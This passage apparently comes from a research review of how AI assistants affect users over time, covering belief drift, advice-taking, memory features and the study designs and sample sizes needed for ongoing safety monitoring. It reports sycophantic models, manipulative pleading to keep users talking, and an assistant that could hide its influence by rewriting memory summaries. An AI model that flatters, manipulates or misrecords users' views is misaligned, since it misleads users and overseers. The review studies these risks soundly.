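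Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to write romantic messages and less likely to stop.

The automatic labels add some uncertainty. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human readers on 77.9% of a test sample. For the most serious features, two researchers checked every message the model had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 expressions of suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 expressions of violent thoughts.

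The logs are still valuable because they can show how a delusion develops from one message to the next, which a survey could not. The published analysis mostly covers what happens within conversations. The logs could also help to date the first sign of a false belief and show whether the user or the chatbot raised it. They would not show whether the user was becoming ill before the first message.

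### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies as measuring how interactions with models changed real users' ideological views and emotions. One of them, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

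The researchers scored each comment by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. For example, Republicans prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". They compared the change from autumn to winter around the launch with the change between those seasons a year earlier. After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical member of either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic.

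Wang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about users' beliefs than Mitchell and colleagues suggest, because the researchers could not see who used ChatGPT. They used features such as length and predictability to estimate which comments had AI help, and classed the 30% that seemed least human as AI-assisted. On average, their detector gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three of the four seasons in the study predated ChatGPT. The scores may still rank comments usefully, but they can't be read as literal probabilities.

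The study also measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. It attributes the shift to the tendency of AI-assisted comments to echo the posts they answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a reply might therefore post a more partisan comment without becoming more partisan.

Part of the result could also come from how the researchers classified users. They labelled people liberal or conservative based on comments written between June and November 2021. The earlier of the two years they compared began in September 2021, so comments from its first months helped determine the labels.

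Someone with no political leaning might happen to use a few Democratic phrases in their autumn 2021 comments, and the researchers would label them liberal on that basis. Their comments would look liberal that season and neutral in every later one. From autumn to winter, they would seem to become less liberal in the comparison year and stay the same in the ChatGPT year. Subtracting the first change from the second would make it look as if ChatGPT had made them more liberal.

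This bias would be largest for people who post little, because a few chance phrases can decide their label. Wang and colleagues found the increase in polarisation mainly among less active users. They interpret this as a sign that those users relied more on ChatGPT, and those users' comments did come to look more like AI text. The bias may be small. Labelling people only from comments written between June and August 2021 would be a simple way to check.

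Very little research tracks people's political or moral beliefs for months. Mitchell and colleagues note that controlled trials typically last weeks and that field studies can't support causal claims. They list measures of shifting opinion among the tools researchers still need to build. Claims about whether assistants are gradually changing people's politics therefore rest mostly on single conversations and on text from people whose AI use nobody observed.

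### Whether people act on advice

The evidence about decisions is somewhat better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered another survey two to three weeks later.

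By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. A large part of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people say yes to such a question, or how easy the advice was to follow. The gap of 16 percentage points is not a reliable measure of influence either, because the two groups received different kinds of advice, and trying a new recipe counted as following it just as talking to a manager about a promotion did.

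Some of the advice probably matched what people already intended to do. If someone already plans to go to bed earlier and the chatbot recommends it, they can follow the advice without changing their decision. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers could ask people about their plans before the conversation and later compare their actions with those of people who received no advice.

Even so, the answers suggest that people follow AI advice on serious matters too. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated rating placed in the two highest categories of stakes. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Discussing a problem brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with discussing a hobby.

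People who follow an AI's advice may still be using their own judgement. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were poor. Luettgau and colleagues could not test how people respond to dangerous advice, because they filtered out replies that an automated checker judged harmful. A review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. A long study could measure whether people become less careful about bad reasons after months of good advice, which neither experiment did.

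### A flattering adviser

An assistant can also affect decisions by changing whom people consult. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of this with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. In each topic, the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement might do harm.

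Each week, chatbot users rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. This is a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). A randomly chosen user of the flattering chatbot would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 55% of the time.

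The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys and had no assigned chatbot to rate, so it can't show whether using AI at all narrows the gap. The flattering chatbot may have drawn people away from their friends, the neutral one may have put people off AI, or both may have happened.

The neutral chatbot was also more neutral than an ordinary assistant. Language models tend to agree with users, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. The trial compared this chatbot with one that always supported the user, and switching from an ordinary assistant to either of them might have a smaller effect than the difference between the two.

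The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks, which looks more like a quick reaction to the chatbot's manner than a gradual change. But people felt increasingly understood by both chatbots as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering one, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This fits another of their experiments, in which people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand the same problem. After three weeks,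 however, the two groups felt about equally well understood by other people, so any change in the standard had not clearly affected how well understood they felt.

Letting users choose may not solve the problem. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their favourite understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

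### Choosing an AI confidant

A related change appeared in the 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports whom the 981 participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They answered separately for AI and humans, so they could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: start | Would choose AI: end | Would choose a human: start | Would choose a human: end |
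|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The share of people who would choose to confide in a human fell, so people were not simply adding ChatGPT to the friends they already confided in. At the end of the month, more people in every group still preferred a human to ChatGPT.

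Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% can't be attributed to using it. People's views of AI might have changed that month anyway. But preferences hardly moved among people who discussed non-personal subjects, so neither time nor answering the question twice seems enough to explain the change in the other groups. Personal conversations increased the preference for AI by 12.8 percentage points more than non-personal ones did, and reduced the preference for humans by 8.8 points more.

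However, the groups in this comparison already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group but only 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that difference is more than three times its standard error, and random assignment would rarely produce it. Selective dropout might explain it. Most enrolled participants are missing from the analysis, and those who disliked confiding in ChatGPT may have been more likely to leave the personal group. The people who remained in that group would then have been keener on AI from the start, and perhaps also more likely to become keener. The researchers adjusted for initial preference for AI, but that can't fully correct for a difference in how likely people were to change.

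Two shorter experiments in the same paper did include people who talked to a human. Participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

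Most of the final difference in preference for AI came from people who talked to a human stranger and then became more willing to do so again. Of those assigned to a stranger, about 62% had wanted an AI at first, and their preference for AI fell by about 17 points. Of those assigned to the AI, about 68% had wanted one at first, and their preference rose by only about 2 points. The paper presents the difference as evidence that contact with AI leads people to choose it again, but these figures suggest more emphasis on the effect of the human conversations. Talking to a stranger also made people see human listeners as less judgmental than they had expected.

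*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same changes from the 28-day trial. Both papers use data from the same 981 people, so the second report does not make the finding more certain. It gives the changes in the personal group as an 11.6% increase and a 10.3% decrease, but these are percentage points. The increase, from 31.6% to 43.2%, is a relative rise of more than a third.

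The researchers argue that people often come to rely on AI for emotional support by accident, for instance when a request for help with an email turns into a conversation about a difficult colleague. The open-ended group, whose members talked about whatever they liked, tests this idea better than the personal group, whose members were given personal subjects to discuss every day. Only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its members' preference for AI rose almost as much. Their preference for humans fell by 5.4 points, not significantly different from the change in the non-personal group. Ordinary conversation therefore seems to have made people more willing to confide in AI, but the evidence that it made them less willing to confide in humans is weaker.

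## Assistants with memory as an influence and as a record

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better understood by a chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it retained nothing from earlier conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can now carry information about a user from one conversation to later ones, which might strengthen whatever influence they have. Their memory also stores some of what the user used to think, so it might help researchers look for belief drift.

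### How an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory comes from software around the language model, which stores text about the user and adds some of it to the context window, the text the model reads before it replies. The model itself does not change. Some of the stored text is saved facts, short notes such as "is vegetarian". Some assistants also keep a running summary, a longer description of the user that the system keeps rewriting. Others search old conversations and add only the passages that seem relevant to the current request.

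According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began with saved facts in April 2024 and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past conversations, and in June 2026 it began releasing a much more capable version. ChatGPT can also look up specific details in old chats. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported in January 2026 that it had become better at this and now showed which chats it had used.

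OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may draw on users' files and connected apps such as Gmail, but does not search their history for every reply. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, though the summary leaves some things out. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) notes that Gemini can use a person's web search history and that Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

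Memories can also describe a user's state of mind. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT memory about a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. An assistant that reads this note before discussing a job offer may recommend more caution than it would to a stranger. That could help if the note is accurate, but not if the user was just having a bad day when they wrote the original message.

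### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind's trial in *Tailored to you* tested how such personalisation affects people. For five days, participants spent 15–20 minutes a day talking with a chatbot about a set topic to do with their relationships, such as their boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One had no personal information, one received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire about things like their personality, politics and recent life events. Participants in all three groups filled in the questionnaire.

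Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups. The analysis covers 992 people. They clearly noticed the personalisation, but most of the changes during the trial happened in every group. People came to feel closer to the chatbot and rate it as more competent, and they found it more useful with each session. By the end they were more willing to accept that people might share intimate information with a chatbot (by 0.74 points) or seek friendship from one (by 0.47 points). As with closeness, repeated questioning could explain some of these changes.

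The two kinds of personalisation did make some difference:

| Outcome | Memory, compared with no personalisation | Questionnaire, compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Readiness to take its advice, first session | 0.34 points lower | 0.39 points lower |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, at the end | 0.22 points lower | 0.15 points lower |
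| Comfort asking an expert for advice, relative to asking a chatbot | No significant difference | 0.30 points higher |
| Personal disclosures in messages | Rose faster | No significant difference on average |

The researchers suggest that people resisted advice in the first session because a chatbot that seems to know them too soon feels intrusive. This cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the ordinary one. The instructions told them to avoid generic replies, which a model with no information about the user might do by giving odd advice. By the fifth day the gap had shrunk by about half in the questionnaire group but had not clearly changed in the memory group.

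To measure disclosure, the researchers used a language model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count rose by 0.16 per session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory, yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing. A company that tracked emotional disclosure in its logs might see an increase after it introduced memory, even if its users felt no more attached than before. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or correct it for the number of tests they ran.

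They also report that people in the memory and ordinary groups became less comfortable seeking advice from other people, while the questionnaire group did not. They suggest that a chatbot with a file of personal data feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can more easily replace one. But the chatbots differed in how much they knew. The profile was complete on the first day, based on a questionnaire that took people 26 minutes on average, while the memory started empty. The trial therefore cannot show whether the source or the amount of information mattered.

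### Impossible uses for a paperclip

After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip. They could open an AI window with 20 ready-made suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The researchers promised 10 cents for each plausible use and an extra $2 for a full list of 20, but they paid everyone the maximum.

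People in the memory group accepted, on average, 0.12 more impossible suggestions than people without personalisation, and people in the questionnaire group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant. The standard errors were 0.20, so an average increase much above half a suggestion is unlikely in either group.

I doubt this task measures overreliance well. Copying an impossible suggestion carried no direct penalty, so someone short of ideas could sensibly paste in the whole list and collect 10 cents for each plausible item. One of the "impossible" uses, replacing a compass needle, works if the paperclip is magnetised. The suggestions were also the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships, so knowing the user gave the chatbot no advantage. In a closer test, the chatbot would give participants advice about their own lives that contained a mistake, and researchers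 would tell them about it afterwards.

### Four weeks of memory

In their trial of warm and cool models, Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could use a participant's earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it could and 33.0 when it could not. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional or social health.

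The memory feature shifted how people saw the model by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, from a tool towards a friend, although the average participant still saw it as a tool. A warm manner had about five times as large an effect. Memory also made AI seem more conscious to people, by 4.5 points.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that memory added little because people using a warm model already feel that it knows them. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cool model did. If this explanation is right, memory should have larger effects in cool models than in warm ones. The trial randomised both features, so its data could be used to test this.

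Neither trial lasted long enough to show what memory does. On the fifth day of the DeepMind trial, the chatbot could draw on only four conversations, or little more than an hour of talk. Kirk and colleagues' sessions lasted five to ten minutes, so even their model had at most about three hours of conversation in memory by the end. ChatGPT may have several years of a user's conversations to draw on, and perhaps their email too.

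Small effects could also build up. In the DeepMind trial, closeness rose by an estimated 0.03 points more per session with memory than without it, but the standard error was also 0.03, so the result is compatible with no effect. If the estimate were correct and the rise continued, the gap would reach 0.6 points after another 20 sessions. A rapid increase is less likely given the four-week trial, in which memory did not make the models any more likeable.

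Memory may also matter most when people are free to leave. Someone who has spent a year telling one assistant about their family may stay with it to avoid explaining everything again. Both trials paid people to come back, so the trials could hardly detect this effect.

### Does stored context make a model more agreeable?

Memory gives a model more information about what its user wants to hear, which could make it more sycophantic. To test this, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and collected an average of 90 requests from each. They then asked several models for advice on ten disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

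| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, so they contained no extra information about the students. But they came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues point out that this instruction may have caused more of the sycophancy than the memories did. A company could change such an instruction without deleting any stored memories.

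The students also rated how closely explanations of American policy matched their own politics. Context made the explanations match more closely only when the model had guessed the student's views correctly, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This suggests that political mirroring could grow as an assistant learns more about someone, but the study did not follow individual users over time.

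In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models agreed with claims that called for correction or doubt. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

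The profile's position also mattered. Adding the profile after a long conversation about maths and science raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.9 points, and adding it after a long conversation with the same invented user raised agreement by 1.8 points. The effect of memory therefore depends on product details that users cannot see.

*PersistBench* (2026) reports much higher rates. Most of the models it tested nearly always endorsed beliefs stored in their memory, with an average failure rate of 98.6% on financial questions. Turning memory off reduced the failures substantially. These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, because the test's memories could state the user's belief outright, leaving the model less to infer than a general profile would. But people do tell assistants their beliefs, and assistants can use those statements much later. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses the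 term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where an old statement shapes the answer to a new request that it should not affect.

All these experiments measured models' replies, so they did not show that anyone's beliefs changed. Memory could create a loop in which a user mentions a tentative belief, the assistant stores it and later agrees with it, and the user comes back more certain. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that remembers everything, one that remembers facts but not opinions, or one without memory, and ask about their opinions in a separate survey.

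### Asking about a changed mind

An assistant that stores earlier statements could also help a user notice a change in their views. Suppose someone says in March that they would never lend money to their brother, and in September asks how to word a loan agreement with him. The assistant could show the user the earlier statement and ask what had changed. It could also count such reversals over a year and tell the user, or a researcher with the user's permission, how many came after advice it had given.

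The program would have to recognise that both statements concern the same question, and then compare them. Imagine that it labels each statement as for or against something and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Even if a user has not changed their mind, the two labels will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If 5% of the user's opinions have really changed, the share of flags that are correct is

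(0.05 × 0.82)/(0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.18) ≈ 19%.

Here 0.82 is the chance that the labels differ when the opinion has changed. About four flags in five would be false, so the assistant should ask the user before it reports anything. It should ask for their present view before showing them the old one, because people like to appear consistent. Asking could also change their mind, which might be good for the user but would spoil the measurement.

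No major assistant is known to check for belief drift in this way. The closest feature in use is OpenAI's safety summaries, which are temporary notes about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety tasks writes them, and they stay in use even if the user turns memory off. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The notes are meant to make the next reply safer, so they don't measure whether the user is getting better or worse.

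ChatGPT also offers a yearly recap, but only to users who have turned on both saved memories and chat history, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. The recap does not test whether a user's views have changed.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a prototype companion with memory for 14 days and compared its estimates of their emotions with their own reports over 1,093 sessions. The companion estimated how agitated people were less accurately than how pleasant their feelings were or how much in control they felt. People's sense of being understood had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates, so a user's sense that an assistant knows them is poor evidence that its record is right. The companion also sometimes failed to retain people's corrections.

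In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called Day for a month, then revealed the profiles it had kept of them and its hidden goals for each conversation. Seeing these left some participants feeling empowered and others disenchanted.

### Who writes the record

Existing memories would make poor evidence of belief drift, because companies designed them to keep assistants helpful. OpenAI's system updates a memory as time passes, so that "You’re going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went. This keeps the assistant from suggesting restaurants for a trip that is over. But if the system treats opinions the same way, "opposes nuclear power" may become "supports nuclear power", with no record of the earlier view. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories, which could preserve part of the change.

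Repeated summarising also loses details. In the DeepMind trial, a model wrote each day's memory from the previous summary and the latest conversation, so a detail lasted only if every rewrite kept it. If each rewrite kept a given detail 95% of the time, about 21% of details would remain after 30 rewrites. The model keeps what it treats as important, which might not include a passing remark about no longer calling a friend.

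Users also shape the record, because they can correct a memory, delete it or hold a temporary chat that creates none. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but leaves the original in place. People have good reasons to use these controls and should have them. But they will probably remove mostly what embarrasses or upsets them, so the gaps will be largest where a safety researcher most needs information. Like a donated chat history, a memory leaves out most of what happens away from the assistant.

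The most serious problem is that the assistant under study writes the summaries used as evidence. Suppose a user complains about their partner, the assistant suggests that the partner is controlling, and the user replies "maybe". If the summary records that the user has a controlling partner, the next conversation will start from that assumption. A researcher comparing the summaries would see the user's belief appear to grow firmer, although the assistant's note had added the certainty. The assistant could also hide its influence by recording a belief it had encouraged as one the user had always held.

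Asking the assistant what the user used to think would not solve this. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether models go along with a memory they never stored. If a user asks "Didn't I always think this?", the assistant might therefore say yes whatever the record shows.

An independent log would avoid several of these problems:

| | Assistant's memory | Independent log |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | What the model considers useful | Every message, with its date |
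| If the user changes their mind | May replace the old view | Keeps both views |
| If the company updates the model | May start keeping different things | Keeps the same things |
| Who interprets it | The system that talks to the user | A separate program that stays the same, or a person |

The log would need the user's consent and much stronger privacy protection than a short summary would. It should also include the memory text supplied to the model before each reply. Without it, a researcher might see an assistant suddenly advise against a new job and not know that the memory text included a note about the user's fear of failure. ChatGPT can show users some of the sources behind a reply, but OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that influenced the reply.

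## Using long-term measurement as continuing safety evidence

A company that wants to use an independent log as safety evidence must first decide what claim it is trying to support. "The assistant does not harm its users" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the people, the comparison group, the outcome, the period and the largest harm the company would tolerate. For example, a company might claim that over 12 months, adults with access to its assistant become at most 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than similar adults without access, and that the assistant seriously harms fewer than one in 10,000 of the adults with access.

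A safety claim has to allow for some harm because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose a company claims that its assistant increases loneliness by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial estimates an increase of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.12. The trial does not support the claim, even though the increase is not statistically significant, because the interval includes effects larger than 0.1. The whole interval would have to be below 0.1.

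### Change, cause and manipulation

A company needs to know whether its users changed, whether the assistant caused the change, and whether it did so by manipulation. Manipulation usually means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for example with false claims, guilt or a hidden aim. Repeated surveys can detect change, and random assignment can show whether the assistant caused it, but judging manipulation requires examining what the assistant wrote.

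No single score can show whether users changed, whether the assistant caused the change, whether it manipulated them, and whether it harmed them. Someone who grows lonelier after a divorce has changed, but not because of the assistant. If the assistant explains the evidence on a useless supplement and the user stops buying it, the assistant caused the change without manipulating anyone. An assistant that pleads with a user not to close the app is manipulative even if the user closes it anyway. An assistant can also do harm without manipulation, for instance if people call their relatives less because they can get recipes faster from the assistant.

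Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their work on disempowerment. They do not count a change in behaviour, or even the loss of a skill, as harmful in itself. For example, people who have GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars. They also accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others. In one of their examples, someone who values a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their position. A survey would find no change in the person's beliefs or abilities, yet they have acted against their own values.

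Judging how an assistant influences a user also requires knowing what the user wanted. Phang and colleagues point out that a model which encourages a discouraged language learner to continue is trying to influence them, but towards a goal they chose. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a model pushed someone into emotional use or went along with what the person already wanted. Researchers could therefore ask people at the start what they hope to use the assistant for and how much they would like to rely on it. If someone who wanted help with essays later asks the assistant to settle every quarrel, researchers could compare that use with the original intention, though the user may be content with the change.

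### A standing programme

A company could collect this evidence continuously, much as drug makers monitor side effects after a medicine goes on sale. It would first invite a random sample of new users to take part when they sign up. This avoids the weakness of OpenAI's voice study, which followed people only after they had become heavy users. But more than 900 million people already use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the company should also enrol existing users shortly before it introduces a major feature.

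Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent" for long studies, which lets people revise their permission during the study. Someone who agreed in January to share conversations about spreadsheets may feel differently in June, when they are asking about a divorce.

Before the first conversation, participants would answer questions about their loneliness, social contact, whom they consult about decisions, and a few of their opinions. They would answer twice, a week or two apart, to check how reliable their scores are.

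The company would then randomize access through either a holdout or a staggered release. In a holdout, a randomly chosen group goes without the new model or feature for the whole study. In a staggered release, everyone gets it eventually, but at randomly assigned times. If four groups start in January, April, July and October, the October group serves as a comparison for the first nine months. After that, the company can still compare people with different lengths of use, but nobody is left without the feature. A staggered release is easier to justify to users, but a holdout is better at detecting slow effects.

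Either design measures only the effect of what the company withholds. To measure the effect of having an assistant at all, a company would have to delay some people's access to its assistant, and many of them would use a competitor's instead.

Participants would answer the same questions after one, three, six and twelve months, even if they had stopped using the assistant, since people who stop may differ from those who continue. Analysts would compare the groups' averages and count the people who were doing much worse than at the start.

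Finally, the company would have to decide what it would do about the results before seeing any of them. For instance, it might start an investigation if the estimated harm exceeded 0.05 standard deviations, and stop the release if the whole confidence interval lay above that level. Otherwise, the company could easily explain away a bad result after spending a year on the model.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a company tests for harm every month at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Tests on the same people overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real harm. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for a minor response, such as reading more conversations with permission, than for withdrawing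 a model.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group to detect an average difference of d standard deviations, with 80% power at the 5% level, is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

A study with 80% power would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For d = 0.1, that requires about 1,570 people in each group. If researchers adjust for a baseline score that correlates at ρ with the final one, they can multiply this number by 1 − ρ². This reduces it to about 565 if the correlation is 0.8, but only to about 1,180 if it is 0.5, which may be more realistic over a year.

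With 565 people per group and a correlation of 0.8, the confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If the assistant has no effect, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.1. If the true harm is 0.05, which the company would tolerate, the chance drops to about 29%. A company that expects a small harm therefore needs a larger study to show that the harm is acceptable.

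Ruling out rare harms requires following far more people. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance of finding no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate consistent with finding no cases at 95% confidence. To show that a harm affects fewer than one in 10,000 users, a company would have to follow about 30,000 people and find no cases. If it found one case, it would need to follow about 47,000.

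| What the study should do | People needed |
|---|---|
| Detect an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 per group |
| The same, with a baseline correlated at 0.8 | 565 per group |
| Detect an average shift of 0.05, with the same baseline | 2,260 per group |
| Show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000, if it finds no cases | 30,000 in total |
| Detect a rise in a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 per group |

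The last row matters for harms that also occur without AI. Some people in any large group will develop psychosis, so a company can't realistically expect to find no cases and has to compare rates instead. Only a company with very many users could run a trial of that size.

The calculation for zero cases also assumes that the researchers recognise every case. If they miss half, they need 60,000 people. A more sensitive classifier helps but raises more false alarms, and OpenAI says it has to accept some of these to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000, it will flag about 30 in a sample of 30,000, and someone must check them. Even after a successful result, many people could still be affected, because one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users is 90,000 people.

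A study can need fewer people if it counts the users who get much worse instead of comparing averages. Suppose an assistant makes 1% of users worse by two standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. The average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, which takes about 14,100 people per group to detect, even with the good baseline. If analysts instead count the people who worsen by more than measurement error would normally produce, the share rises from 2.5% to about 3.4%, which takes only about 6,000 people per group to detect.

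Incomplete take-up increases the number of participants a study needs. Suppose a company randomly offers some people a free subscription, and 60% of them use an assistant, compared with 40% of the others. The offer changes the behaviour of only a fifth of the group, so an effect of 0.1 on those people appears as a difference of 0.02 between the groups. Detecting that takes 25 times as many participants as detecting a difference of 0.1. This makes it difficult to measure the effect of having any assistant at all, now that people can get one elsewhere.

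### When the model changes during the study

The model behind a chatbot can change several times within a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, as described in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A system card is a company's safety report on a model. Someone who joined a study on the day GPT-5.1 came out could have used GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 before OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026.

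A study that surveyed this person only at the beginning and end would measure the combined effect of all these models. If one made users more dependent and the next made them less so, the two effects could cancel out. The results would also arrive after the company had replaced the model that people started with.

The simplest solution is to study the service instead of the model. Researchers could compare a year of using ChatGPT, including whatever updates OpenAI makes, with a year without it. This matches what users experience, but it cannot show which model to fix, and the results may not apply to the next year because the updates may be different.

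A company could also keep a random group on the old model for a year, but this may be unethical if the new one is safer. For example, OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, so withholding it for a year would have been hard to defend. Delaying each new model by a few weeks for a random group is more acceptable, as long as the company exempts urgent safety fixes, but it would measure only short-term effects.

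For slower effects, researchers could score every model version on the same tests of shared traits such as warmth and sycophancy, then check whether users' outcomes depend on how much of each trait they have experienced. If warmth increased users' attachment to several models, it would probably do so with the next warm model too. But a new model could still affect people through a trait that nobody measured.

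The replacement itself can also affect users. Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Feeling Better* proposes recording how much warning people had, how distressed they were, and whether they found support elsewhere. It cites evidence that advance warning reduces the feeling of loss. A staggered release could test this by randomly varying how much warning users get.

### What companies publish

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. This is among the few company figures that count people. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to more than one of these groups, so the percentages should not be added. If the attachment rate had stayed the same until February 2026, when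 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people would have shown possible signs of heightened attachment.

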